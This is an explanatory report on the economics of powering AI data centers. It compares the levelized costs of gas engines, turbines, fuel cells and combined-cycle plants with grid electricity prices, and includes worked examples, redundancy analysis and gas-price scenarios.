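# The cost of on-site and off-grid power for AI data centers compared with grid supply

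## On-site power, grid power and how their costs are measured

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run AI models. The largest sites draw hundreds of megawatts, and developers have announced campuses of more than a gigawatt (1,000 MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Until recently, almost all of these sites bought their electricity from the public grid and kept diesel generators for outages. Since 2024, a growing number have built gas-fired power plants beside the computing halls. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, which means generation on the customer's side of the utility meter, whether or not the site also has a grid connection. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industries, counted 75 GW of binding equipment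 orders for such plants in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* They expected about 3 GW of US computing capacity to run on these plants by the end of 2026.

### Why data centers generate their own power

The main reason is time. A data center can be operational in two to three years, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a 100,000-GPU cluster in four months, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025).

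A grid connection usually takes longer. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) assigns US states waits of 2.5 to 5 years and cites queues of more than five years in some regions. The state figures use the time new power plants spent getting connected between 2018 and 2023 as a stand-in for the wait large customers face, so the wait for a particular data center could be shorter or much longer.

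Grid connections are delayed partly because the utility has to study how each large load would affect the network and then build lines and substations. Speculative requests add to the delay. Developers file requests with several utilities at once, and by mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests, 68 percent of them from applicants who did not control the land. Pandey and colleagues report that developers in Texas were requesting tens of gigawatts a month, while approvals over a whole year totaled barely more than 1 GW. Other countries have delays too. The IEA describes long queues in many regions, and several jurisdictions have imposed moratoriums on new data centers. On-site plants also face delays from equipment deliveries and air permits, but a developer can often get through these sooner.

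### How a site connects to the grid

Holbrook and colleagues sort sites by what can flow through the connection.

- **Grid-supplied:** the grid delivers all the power, and on-site generators run only as backup.
- **Grid-parallel:** on-site generators and grid imports can both serve the load.
- **Export-only:** on-site generators serve the load and may sell their surplus, but the site has no right to import.
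- **Off-grid:** on-site generators serve the load with no operating grid connection.

The term "grid-parallel" covers very different arrangements. Suppose a data center needs 1,000 MW. If it has 250 MW of its own generation and the right to import 1,000 MW, it buys 750 MW at full load and can keep running if its whole plant fails. With 1,200 MW of generation and the same import right, it can run entirely on either source. If it has the 1,200 MW plant but can import only 250 MW, at least 750 MW must always come from local resources. If the whole plant then fails, the data center must find 750 MW elsewhere or shut down three quarters of its computing.

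The generators at an export-only site are synchronized with the rest of the network and share in its stability, even though the site may look self-sufficient on paper. An off-grid plant has to keep voltage and frequency steady by itself. Many writers call an off-grid site "islanded", although engineers also use the word for a grid-connected site that temporarily disconnects and runs alone.

On-site power can also be temporary or permanent. Bridge power is on-site generation used until a grid connection arrives. The generators can then become the backup, so the owner doesn't need a separate fleet of diesel generators. xAI used bridge power at Colossus 1, its first large site in Memphis. Permanent on-site power must be reliable enough to supply the site for decades. Some owners plan to keep on-site generation as the main supply and add a grid connection later as backup. Holbrook and colleagues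 have seen projects designed for 99 or 99.9 percent uptime with on-site power alone, rising to 99.9 or 99.99 percent once the grid connection is live.

### How the machines make electricity

A simple-cycle gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades that turn a generator. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted for use on the ground. They usually come in packages of 30 to 60 MW and go from cold to full output in 5 to 10 minutes. Industrial turbines, which are designed for stationary use, range from roughly 5 to 50 MW and take about 20 minutes to reach full output from cold. Both kinds are less efficient when they run well below full load.

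A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine with no extra fuel. A simple-cycle turbine wastes this heat. Pandey and colleagues estimate the efficiency gain at 50 to 80 percent. Large plants use gas turbines of roughly 400 MW each and can exceed a gigawatt, though a small gas turbine can also supply heat to a steam unit. A cold start takes half an hour or more, and assembly on site takes about two years.

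A reciprocating engine works like a much larger car engine. Gas burns in cylinders, and the pistons turn a shaft connected to a generator. High-speed models produce about 0.5 to 4.5 MW each, and medium-speed models produce about 5 to 20 MW. Engines reach full output in around ten minutes. They are more efficient than turbines at 50 to 80 percent of full load, the range in which they often run when a site shares its demand among many units. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than five hundred 4.25 MW engines.

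A solid-oxide fuel cell makes electricity without burning fuel. Oxygen from the air picks up electrons and becomes oxide ions, which pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from natural gas. The reaction produces water and carbon dioxide and drives a current around an external circuit. Bloom Energy, which holds nearly all the data center orders, assembles stacks of about 1 kW into 325 kW generators and installs them by the hundred. The stacks wear out after five or six years, so replacing them is a regular running cost.

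### The shape of an AI training load

Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock for days or months, so power demand hardly changes from hour to hour. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, compare this demand to a firm industrial load, with chip utilization often near 80 percent. In the model of Newkirk and colleagues, a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws 7.3 kW on average and 8.5 kW at most, a ratio of 0.86. Power demand from inference, which is answering users' requests with a trained model, varies with the time of day and the day of the week.

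Within a second or two a training load looks quite different. The chips compute in lockstep and then pause to exchange results before any of them can continue. Because they all pause together, their swings add up instead of averaging out, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. Estimates of the drop vary:

- Mughees and colleagues describe a fall from near-full power to an idle level of 20 to 25 percent within seconds.
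- *EasyRider* (2026) gives losses of 80 to 95 percent of the load in fractions of a second, recurring every few seconds.
- A trace of eight servers training a Llama model shows swings of up to 60 percent. It appears in COMPASS's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a white paper from a University of Texas research consortium.

How much of this reaches the generators is less certain. Almost all the simulation studies surveyed in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) use load profiles that are synthetic or derived from telemetry. According to the same review, server power supplies slow the fastest changes, so a ramp across a whole facility takes roughly 50 milliseconds.

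Holbrook and colleagues report that power swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second wore down the shafts of the turbine generators at Colossus 1, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries. On a large grid, the momentum of many spinning generators softens such swings. An off-grid site has to buy batteries, flywheels or supercapacitors to do the same job, and the price of a turbine or engine does not include them.

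### Levelized cost

A power plant costs a great deal before it produces anything, while a grid customer pays month by month. Levelized cost puts the two on one scale: it is the discounted lifetime cost of a power source divided by the discounted electricity it delivers, in dollars per MWh. If costs and output stay the same every year, the ratio reduces to a formula that the US National Laboratory of the Rockies gives in NLR's *Simple Levelized Cost of Energy (LCOE) Calculator Documentation*. Converted to dollars per MWh, it reads:

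Levelized cost = 1,000 × (C × R + F) / (8,760 × k) + (P × H) / 1,000 + V

- C is the capital cost, in dollars per kW of capacity.
- R is the capital recovery factor, the share of the capital cost that the owner must earn back each year. It equals i(1 + i)^n / [(1 + i)^n − 1], where i is the discount rate and n the number of years.
- F is fixed operation and maintenance, such as wages, in dollars per kW per year.
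- k is the capacity factor, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.
- P is the price of gas, in dollars per million British thermal units (MMBtu).
- H is the heat rate, in Btu per kWh.
- V is variable maintenance, in dollars per MWh.

The formula leaves out taxes, replacement parts and interest during construction. The US Energy Information Administration's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026) uses a fuller version, which replaces R with a "fixed charge factor" that covers taxes and construction finance.

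The annual capital charge for bridge power depends heavily on the number of years over which the owner recovers the plant's cost. At a discount rate of 7 percent, R is 0.094 over 20 years and 0.244 over five, so recovering the whole cost in five years makes the annual charge 2.6 times as high. Reselling the machines, or using them later as backup, lowers the charge.

Heat rate is the fuel burned per unit of electricity, so lower is better. Dividing 3,412, the number of Btu in a kWh, by the heat rate in Btu per kWh gives the efficiency. EIA's *What is the efficiency of different types of power plants?* gives examples in which a heat rate of 10,500 means an efficiency of about 33 percent and one of 7,500 means about 45 percent. Every extra dollar per MMBtu on the gas price adds $10.50 per MWh at the first plant and $7.50 at the second. The formula applies in any country, but where gas costs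 several dollars more per MMBtu than in the United States, fuel can outweigh all other costs and an efficient generator is worth more.

Capacity factor and load factor are easy to confuse. EIA defines a generator's capacity factor as its actual output over a period divided by its maximum possible output. Electropedia's *load factor* (1973), an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, defines a customer's load factor as consumption over a period divided by what the customer would have used at peak demand throughout.

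A plant's capacity factor can change its levelized cost severalfold, because its fixed costs are the same however much it runs. EIA gives the example of a wind turbine with fixed costs of $220,000 per MW per year. Spread over 30 percent of the hours in a year, that comes to $84 per MWh; at 90 percent it would be $28. The same applies to a gas plant's fixed costs. EIA evaluates simple combustion turbines at a capacity factor of 10 percent, because utilities mostly run them at peak demand. A data center runs its turbines most of the year, so EIA's levelized cost for these machines is far too high for that use.

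### Three meanings of cost

Published statements about the cost of on-site power can contradict each other. COMPASS rates the energy cost of on-site power as low, while Pandey and colleagues call on-site power structurally much more expensive than grid power in most cases. Much of the conflict arises because they count costs differently. COMPASS lists the costs of building and maintaining the plant separately and rates both as high. Pandey and colleagues include the cost of spare machines in the price of the power.

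The cost at the generator's terminals is the levelized cost of one machine running steadily, with no spares. It is the right figure for choosing between, say, an engine and a turbine at the same site and gas price, but not for deciding whether to leave the grid, because no single machine is as dependable as a grid connection. Pandey and colleagues put average US grid uptime at 99.93 percent over ten years.

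To make that decision, the developer needs the complete-site cost, which is the cost per MWh used on site, including spare capacity, backup and standby charges. A standby charge is what a utility bills for holding power ready for a customer that normally generates its own. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a site with a peak load of 200 MW. Using 11 MW engines, the site needs 26 of them, or 286 MW. Twenty-three share the load at about 80 percent output, and three are spares to cover maintenance. Using 30 MW aeroderivative turbines, it needs nine, or 270 MW. Seven run, one is ready to start if another fails, and one is in reserve. The overbuild, which is installed capacity divided by peak load, is 1.43 for the engines and 1.35 for the turbines.

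Overbuilding lowers a plant's capacity factor, which raises the fixed cost of each MWh. If the plant serves the whole load and exports nothing, its capacity factor equals the load factor divided by the overbuild ratio. If the 200 MW is a peak and the load factor is 0.86, the server ratio from Newkirk and colleagues, the engines run at a capacity factor of 60 percent. The fixed cost per MWh is then one and a half times what it would be at 90 percent. Very large sites with small machines need proportionally fewer spares. At the Shackelford County campus, Pandey and colleagues attribute an overbuild of only 10 to 17 percent to redundancy.

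The reliability a site needs also depends on its workload. Large GPU clusters fail often enough on their own that a training run can tolerate some power interruptions, so a site that only trains models can spend less on spare equipment. A fair comparison therefore sets a reliability requirement before comparing costs. Newkirk and colleagues do this by requiring each off-grid design, in most of their results, to meet the full load in 99 percent of hours.

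Marginal cost is the fuel and variable maintenance cost of one more MWh from a plant that is already built (the last two terms of the formula). The capital is spent whether or not the plant runs, so an owner needs only the marginal cost to decide each hour whether to generate or import. In *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (2026), a combined-cycle plant has a running cost of $20.8 per MWh, and the 2023 day-ahead wholesale price was below that in 41.9 percent of hours. A grid-parallel site, unlike an off-grid one, could have bought power in some of those hours and saved its gas. The saving would have been smaller than the price gap because a customer also pays the utility for delivery.

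## What a megawatt-hour from turbines, engines and fuel cells costs to produce

At 2026 prices, a plant of gas engines with spare units produces power for about $100 per MWh if the owner recovers the investment over ten years, and about $84 over 20 years. Power from aeroderivative turbines costs within a few dollars of that, and power from fuel cells costs roughly a quarter more at US gas prices. These are levelized costs, and they depend heavily on the gas price, the number of spare machines and the years over which the owner recovers the investment.

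### Inputs for plants ordered in 2026

The best evidence on the capital cost of the smaller machines comes from analysts who track equipment orders. Pandey and colleagues put both aeroderivative turbines and engines at $1,700 to $2,000 per kW, industrial turbines at $1,500 to $1,800 and fuel cells at $3,000 to $4,000. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) has the same ranges for engines and fuel cells. Its engine price includes the generator set, switchgear, controls, enclosure, civil works, commissioning and standard permitting, but excludes fuel and major off-site utility works.

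The machine may be only about half of an installed plant's price. Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that has started selling turbines, took its first order at roughly $1,000 per kW, which covers the hardware but not shipping, commissioning or the rest of the plant.

Official figures can understate what a plant ordered today would cost. EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) lists large combined-cycle plants at $1,032 to $1,086 per kW, even after a 20 percent increase for recent shortages. Those figures are for plants that would start running in 2026, whose owners ordered the turbines years ago. In Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an annual comparison by the investment bank, the range is $1,450 to $2,100 per kW, but a developer who orders today faces recent quotes of $2,400 to $2,600 for plants that would open after 2028. E3's *RECOST Q3 2026* (2026), a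 consultancy's cost forecast, shows no sign of prices easing this decade.

By contrast, EIA overestimates the cost of fuel cells. It lists $8,287 per kW for a 10 MW plant, more than twice what data center buyers pay. It has no entry for natural gas engines, which now account for many of the orders.

| Machine | Capital cost, $ per kW | Heat rate, Btu per kWh | Maintenance | Major work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
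| Aeroderivative turbine | 1,700–2,000 (Pandey and colleagues); 2,275 (EIA) | 9,447 (EIA) | $5.97 per MWh plus $9.99 per kW a year (EIA) | Overhaul, sometimes by swapping the core |
| Reciprocating engine | 1,700–2,000 (Pandey and colleagues) | 8,000–9,000 (Rabobank) | $12 per MWh (assumed) | Major overhaul at 60,000–80,000 hours |
| Fuel cell | 3,000–4,000 (Pandey and colleagues) | 6,000–7,000 (Pandey and colleagues) | $0.72 per MWh plus $37.77 per kW a year (EIA), plus new stacks | New stacks every 5–6 years |
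| Combined cycle | 1,450–2,100; recent quotes 2,400–2,600 (Lazard) | 6,475–6,550 (Lazard) | $2.75–5.00 per MWh plus $10.00–25.50 per kW a year (Lazard) | 30-year plant life |

Gas at Henry Hub, the Louisiana pipeline junction whose price is the US benchmark, averaged $2.93 per MMBtu from June to August 2026, according to Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026). The calculations below use $4 to allow about a dollar for transport to the site and price increases.

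### The engine case worked in full

This example uses a site with a peak load of 200 MW and a load factor of 0.85. Its owner buys engines at $1,850 per kW with an overbuild of 1.4, pays 9 percent for capital and wants to recover the cost in ten years. The engines burn 8,500 Btu per kWh. The calculation below is for each kilowatt of peak load.

1. The owner buys 1.4 kW of engines, which cost 1.4 × $1,850 = $2,590.
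2. At 9 percent over ten years the capital recovery factor is 0.1558, so the plant has to earn $404 a year.
3. A load factor of 0.85 means the site uses 8,760 × 0.85 = 7,446 kWh a year, or 7.446 MWh. Dividing $404 by 7.446 gives a capital cost of **$54 per MWh**.
4. Fuel costs 8,500 × $4 / 1,000 = **$34 per MWh**.
5. Maintenance adds **$12 per MWh**.

The total is $100 per MWh. For the whole site, that means 280 MW of engines costing $518 million and a total cost of about $149 million a year, including about $51 million for gas.

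Spreading the capital cost over 20 years lowers the capital recovery factor to 0.1095. This reduces the capital cost to $38 per MWh and the total to $84, excluding the cost of rebuilding the engines around year 10.

Several of the inputs are uncertain, but they don't all matter equally:

- Each 0.1 of overbuild adds $3.90 per MWh over ten years.
- A load factor of 0.70 instead of 0.85 adds about $12.
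- Raising the cost of capital from 7 to 12 percent also adds about $12.
- A heat rate at either end of Rabobank's range changes the total by only $2.

The maintenance figure is the least reliable input, because service contracts are private and EIA offers no benchmark. If maintenance cost $4 less, engines would be cheaper than aeroderivative turbines instead of slightly more expensive.

The formula also omits taxes. Lazard solves for the power price at which shareholders earn 12 percent after tax, with 60 percent of the money borrowed at 8 percent. This gives a capital cost of $25 per MWh for its cheapest combined-cycle plant, while the simple formula gives $18 at 9 percent with the same plant price, life and running hours. So a tax-paying owner would probably need more than $100 per MWh from the engine plant.

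### Spare machines

Engineers describe redundancy relative to N, the number of machines needed to carry the load. An N+1 plant can carry the full load if one machine fails. An N+1+1 plant can do so even if another machine is out for maintenance at the time. Vendors recommend at least N+1.

In the two 200 MW examples from Pandey and colleagues, one site has 26 engines of 11 MW and the other has nine turbines of 30 MW. If one of the 23 running engines stops, the other 22 raise their output slightly and the data center loses no power. The seven running turbines are already at about 95 percent of full output, so if one stops, the other six can supply only 180 MW until an eighth has started, which takes 5 to 10 minutes. Until then, a battery has to supply the missing 20 MW or the site has to reduce its computing. The battery can be small, because 20 MW for ten minutes is only 3.3 MWh.

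Nineteen engines at full output could carry the 200 MW. Adding two for N+1+1 redundancy would bring the overbuild to 1.16, compared with 1.43 in the example. The example's other five engines allow the whole fleet to run below full load, which reduces wear and makes maintenance easier to schedule. An owner who left them out would save about $10 per MWh in capital over ten years but spend part of that on extra maintenance.

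Machine size strongly affects reliability. S&P Global (2026) cites a common estimate that a combined-cycle plant is unexpectedly out of service 2 percent of the time, in addition to scheduled maintenance. Suppose every machine fails at that rate and failures are independent.

- A single plant with no spare leaves the site dark for about 175 hours a year.
- With one of the nine turbines always in maintenance, the site is short of some power about 1 percent of the time, or 90 hours a year.
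- With three of the 26 engines always in maintenance, at least five more would have to fail at once. That would happen for less than one hour a year.

These are upper estimates because they assume the load is always at its peak, but they are too optimistic about the gas supply, since an interruption would stop every machine at once.

Large, efficient turbines therefore lose much of their advantage at an off-grid site. Pandey and colleagues note that a site built around heavy-duty turbines might need a complete second power plant. A mixed fleet can avoid this. At Socrates South, a plant built for Meta in Ohio, 15 turbines supply 200 MW and 15 small engines start quickly if a turbine trips. The plant still has 306 MW installed, 1.53 times the 200 MW it supplies.

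Heat also raises the number of machines a site needs. Hot air is less dense, so a turbine produces less power. In the American Southwest, the nine-turbine plant might need ten or eleven, which would raise its overbuild to 1.5 to 1.65. Engines lose less output in hot weather than turbines do.

Redundancy costs the most per MWh at small sites because one spare machine is a large share of the plant. Newkirk and colleagues modeled off-grid gas plants of different sizes in eastern Colorado, with gas at $7.70 per MMBtu and a requirement to meet the load 99 percent of the time. The levelized cost was about $150 per MWh lower at the largest sites than at the smallest. The cost of solar panels with batteries hardly changed with size.

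#### Shackelford County: 2.3 GW for 1.4 GW of computing

OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing. Most of that 64 percent difference is for cooling, because a data center's stated capacity usually covers only the computing equipment and leaves out the chillers, pumps and fans. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a site in Texas needs 1.4 to 1.5 times its computing load in the hottest hours, whether or not it has a grid connection. That puts the campus's peak load at about 1.96 to 2.1 GW.

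Cooling and other building loads account for roughly 0.56 to 0.7 GW of the 0.9 GW gap, and redundancy for the remaining 0.2 to 0.34 GW. Installed capacity is therefore 1.10 to 1.17 times peak load. Applying the 64 percent figure to a site's total load counts the cooling twice, which would add about $18 to $21 per MWh to the cost in the engine case.

Cooling raises the cost per MWh because the owner sizes the plant for the hottest afternoon of the year, and some of that capacity stands idle in winter. If that idle capacity brought the load factor down to 0.70, the engine case would cost about $112 per MWh.

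Pandey and colleagues argue that training sites with bridge power can operate without extra generating capacity for redundancy. With no spares, the cost in the engine case falls to $85 per MWh over ten years.

### The other machines by the same method

The next table uses the same 9 percent cost of capital, 0.85 load factor and $4 gas for all four machines. Costs are in dollars per MWh and include spare machines. The three middle columns assume that capital is recovered over ten years.

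| Machine | Price per kW | Overbuild | Capital | Fuel | Maintenance | Total, 10 years | Total, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | $1,850 | 1.35 | 52 | 38 | 8 | 98 | 82 |
| Reciprocating engine | $1,850 | 1.40 | 54 | 34 | 12 | 100 | 84 |
| Fuel cell | $3,500 | 1.15 | 84 | 26 | 18 | 128 | 108 |
| Combined cycle | $2,500 | 1.50 | 78 | 26 | 7 | 112 | 89 |

**Aeroderivative turbines** burn more gas than engines, but EIA's maintenance figures for them are lower. The difference in total cost is $2 per MWh, much less than the uncertainty in either total. At EIA's price of $2,275 per kW, power from the turbine plant would cost $110 per MWh over ten years. An industrial turbine at $1,650 per kW would save nearly $6 per MWh in capital, but burning 1,400 Btu per kWh more than the aeroderivative would cancel the saving.

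**Fuel cells** use about a quarter less gas than engines, which saves $8 per MWh when gas costs $4 per MMBtu. Their capital cost is $30 per MWh higher, even with fewer spares. The overbuild of 1.15 is an assumption based on Shackelford County, because fuel cells, like the generators there, are small units that a site can install in large numbers.

Bloom does not disclose the price of replacement stacks, but Pandey and colleagues estimate that replacements make up about 65 percent of service costs. A stack price of $700 per kW, a fifth of the system's price, is consistent with that share if EIA's maintenance figures cover all other service costs. At that price, one replacement in year 5 adds $11 per MWh over ten years, and three replacements add $16 per MWh over 20 years. If stacks lasted six years, these figures would fall by $1 to $2. Across the full range of purchase prices, fuel cell power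 costs $116 to $140 per MWh over ten years.

**Combined-cycle plants** have the lowest fuel and maintenance costs, but at current quotes their capital cost is higher than that of engines. The overbuild of 1.5 means three units that can each carry half the load. This N+1 design has no spare while one unit is in maintenance. Adding a fourth unit would raise the total to $139 per MWh over 10 years and $108 over 20.

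Without spares, power from a combined-cycle plant costs $69 per MWh over 20 years, compared with $73 from engines. The combined-cycle plant is therefore cheaper for an owner who plans to run it for decades and has other backup, such as a grid connection. With its own spares, it is more expensive than engines at US gas prices.

### Plant life and rebuilds

Engines need frequent, predictable maintenance. In Caterpillar's example, the cylinder heads and valves need work after 20,000 running hours, and the engine needs a major overhaul after 80,000. Some Jenbacher engines need major work at 60,000 hours. Each engine in the 26-engine plant runs about 7,700 hours a year, so it needs work on the cylinder heads and valves about every two and a half years and a major overhaul after eight to ten.

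A site with 500 engines that each need minor servicing every 2,000 hours would require more than 2,000 services a year. A turbine needs fewer visits, but an overhaul can mean replacing its whole core. Some vendors bring a replacement core and take the worn one away, which shortens the outage.

The 20-year cost of $84 per MWh excludes the rebuild. Each $100 per kW spent on the rebuild in year 10 adds about $0.90 per MWh, so a rebuild at a third of the original price would add a little over $5, bringing the total to about $90. If the engines needed complete replacement at the same price, the cost would return to $100 and the longer life would save nothing. Rabobank, in a follow-up on how on-site plants perform over five to ten years, also expects ten-year rebuilds to limit how low the cost of engines and aeroderivatives can fall.

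A shorter equipment life has a larger effect on cost. To recover the full cost of the equipment in five years, an owner would have to charge $135 per MWh for engines or $132 for aeroderivative turbines. Few owners of bridge power would scrap the machines at that point, though, and selling the engines for half their purchase price would reduce the five-year cost to $106 per MWh. The resale price of a used engine in 2031 therefore affects the cost of bridge power more than any plausible improvement in efficiency.

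On cost alone, fuel cells are less suited to supplying power for a short period before a grid connection. Running them for only five years avoids the first stack replacement, but the electricity still costs $172 per MWh if the equipment is not resold.

### Gas prices in the United States, Europe and Asia

When gas costs $4 per MMBtu, fuel is about a third of the cost of power from engines. The next table varies only the gas price and keeps the ten-year recovery period. Costs are in dollars per MWh.

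| Gas price per MMBtu | Aeroderivative turbine | Reciprocating engine | Fuel cell | Combined cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 88 | 92 | 121 | 105 |
| $4.00 | 98 | 100 | 128 | 112 |
| $7.70 (eastern Colorado, in Newkirk and colleagues' model) | 133 | 132 | 152 | 136 |
| $15.00 | 202 | 194 | 199 | 183 |
| $30.00 | 343 | 321 | 297 | 281 |

Higher gas prices favor more efficient generators. Engines become cheaper than aeroderivative turbines when gas reaches about $6.50 per MMBtu, combined-cycle plants become cheaper than engines at about $10, and fuel cells become cheaper than engines at about $18. These thresholds depend on the overbuild. With an overbuild of only 1.15, an engine fleet would stay cheaper than fuel cells until gas reached about $23.

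European gas prices were well above all of these levels in late 2026. Gas futures rose above €100 per MWh on October 28, according to EconoTimes' *European Gas Futures Top €100/MWh as Winter Supply Risks Grow* (2026). Kennedy (2026), in *US LNG's nine-figure windfall*, compared the rise with late 2021, when Europe also entered the winter with low gas stocks.

The European price is per MWh of gas, and a generator turns only part of that energy into electricity. An engine with a heat rate of 8,500 Btu/kWh uses 2.5 MWh of gas for each MWh of power, so at €100 per MWh of gas, its fuel alone would cost about €249. Fuel for a fuel cell or a combined-cycle plant at 6,500 Btu/kWh would cost about €190. A gas price of €100 per MWh is €29 per MMBtu, close to the last row of the table.

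Neither a price spike before winter nor a return to the old prices is a sound basis for a ten-year calculation. In November Andreas Mundt, president of Germany's Federal Cartel Office, told companies to prepare for higher and more volatile gas prices than those before 2021 (Hoisch, 2026, *Germany should not expect return to low, stable wholesale gas prices soon*).

Japan, South Korea and other Asian importers compete with Europe for many cargoes of liquefied natural gas. IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026) attributes the year's disruption to the Middle East conflict, which damaged export plants and cut shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Shipments had started to recover by summer but were still well below their earlier level. The $15 row illustrates the cost for a buyer in Asia or Europe who pays about half of the October peak. Even at that price, power from engines costs nearly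 twice as much as in the US case.

Some countries also charge for carbon emissions. In Lazard's analysis, a carbon price of $20 a ton adds $8 per MWh to the cost of the cheapest combined-cycle plant, and $60 a ton adds $23 per MWh to the cost of the most expensive. Engines burn about 30 percent more gas per MWh than combined-cycle plants, so their carbon charge would be about 30 percent higher.

### Equipment to steady the load

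According to Holbrook and colleagues, the load swings of 10 to 20 MW at xAI's Colossus 1 wore down the turbine shafts through resonance. Each jump in load slightly twists the shaft between a turbine and its generator. When the jumps arrive at a rate that matches the shaft's natural frequency, the twisting builds up and fatigues the metal.

Deep drops in load also increase pollution, because modern gas turbines burn cleanly only above about half of their rated output, or about 35 percent with upgrades. Below that level, the controls change how the fuel burns, and emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide rise sharply. A turbine plant therefore needs something to absorb the surplus power when thousands of chips pause.

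Power swings involve little energy. A one-second swing of 20 MW is 5.6 kWh. A 200 MW cluster that fell to a quarter of its power for 30 seconds would leave 1.25 MWh to absorb. The equipment must deliver or absorb a lot of power for a short time, and the options differ mainly in how long they can do it.

- **Synchronous condensers** are generators that spin without an engine or turbine behind them. They support the voltage and add momentum to the system for a few seconds. VoltaGrid, which supplies the engines in Shackelford County, combines them with its engine fleets.
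- **Flywheels** store energy in a heavy spinning wheel and can supply or absorb real power for 5 to 30 seconds. Bergen Engines sells them with its engines.
- **Batteries** respond as fast as the load changes and can run for hours, so they can also cover the minutes before a spare turbine starts.
- **Supercapacitors** store charge directly, without a chemical reaction. They supply the first burst when the load on a fuel cell rises, then recharge as the cell catches up.

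Batteries have the clearest prices. Lazard puts the installed cost of a two-hour, 100 MW battery at $270 to $580 per kWh. If the 150 MW of batteries xAI installed at Colossus 1 store two hours of energy, a similar installation would cost $81 million to $174 million. For the 200 MW engine site, a two-hour battery sized for half the peak load would add roughly $6 to $13 per MWh over ten years, including upkeep. Smoothing requires far less than two hours of storage, so a developer might pay less for a device that stores less energy.

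A battery can recover some of its cost by replacing a turbine that would otherwise idle as a reserve. *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) models this tradeoff for data center microgrids. The model includes the annual cost of battery power, the hourly cost of keeping a turbine on with no output, and the reserves that turbines and fuel cells hold.

Off-grid sites also need enough current to clear a short circuit, because a circuit breaker trips when a fault sends a surge of current through it. According to Holbrook and colleagues, engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their rated current, while the electronics of batteries and fuel cells limit them to between 1.2 and 2 times. Ordinary breakers might then fail to trip, so a site with only fuel cells and batteries would need different protection or some spinning machines, such as synchronous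 condensers.

The cost of smoothing is hardest to estimate for fuel cells. Bloom says its systems need no extra equipment for load swings, but industry contacts of Holbrook and colleagues describe about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells. Both could be true if Bloom counts the supercapacitors as part of its system. At that ratio, the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors. The largest existing installation is 58 MW, so nobody has shown what they would cost or how they would perform at that size.

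As a rough check on whether the engine case leaves out too much, Holbrook and colleagues put the power plant for an off-grid site at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. At 1.4 to 1.5 GW of peak load per gigawatt of computing, that is $3,330 to $3,570 per kW of peak load, compared with $2,590 in the engine case. The capital cost would then be $70 to $75 per MWh and the ten-year total $116 to $121. Batteries could explain much of the difference. The rest may be gas connections and other site works, or the higher prices of the fuel cells that some developers choose.

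## What grid power costs a large data center

At 2026 capacity prices, a gigawatt-scale data center in the mid-Atlantic states would pay roughly $74 per MWh for grid power, if energy accounts for $45 of that and the site needs only modest grid-connection work. The average US industrial customer paid $86 per MWh in 2025. But supplying a new site of that size probably costs more than $74 per MWh, because the grid would need new power plants and lines. Regulators are still deciding how much of the difference the site's owner must pay.

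### What industrial customers pay

The average US industrial electricity price rose from $81.30 per MWh in 2024 to $86 in 2025. EIA calculates this average by dividing the revenue from electricity sales by the amount of electricity sold (*Electricity Monthly Update*, 2026). It therefore combines old contracts with new ones and small factories with aluminum smelters, and is not a price that any utility quotes.

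Grid electricity prices in the mainland states vary by a factor of four. The 2024 figures below come from EIA's *Electric Power Annual* (2025), EIA's *2024 Total Electric Industry* and the State of Nebraska's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, which republishes EIA data.

| State | Industrial average, $ per MWh |
|---|---|
| New Mexico | 54 |
| Washington | 66 |
| Georgia | 72 |
| Pennsylvania | 79 |
| Indiana | 82 |
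| Illinois | 88 |
| New York | 92 |
| New Jersey | 119 |
| Massachusetts | 182 |
| California | 215 |

Prices have risen since then in at least some of the cheaper states. Alabama's rose from $72.50 per MWh in 2024 to $77.30 in 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Electricity Price Map*. For a site with a peak load of 1,000 MW and a load factor of 0.85, each $10 per MWh difference in price changes the annual power bill by about $74 million, so the choice of state can affect costs more than the choice of generator.

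### The bill taken apart

The next table calculates an example bill for that 1,000 MW site in the territory of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and the wholesale market for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. The capacity price is real, but the other three inputs are round assumptions chosen to show how each charge converts to dollars per MWh.

| Part of the bill | Input | $ per MWh |
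|---|---|---|
| Energy | Average wholesale price of $45 per MWh | 45 |
| Capacity | $325 per MW-day on 1,000 MW | 16 |
| Transmission and delivery | $6 per kW of peak load per month | 10 |
| Connection works | $200 million, repaid over 20 years at 9 percent | 3 |
| Total | | 74 |

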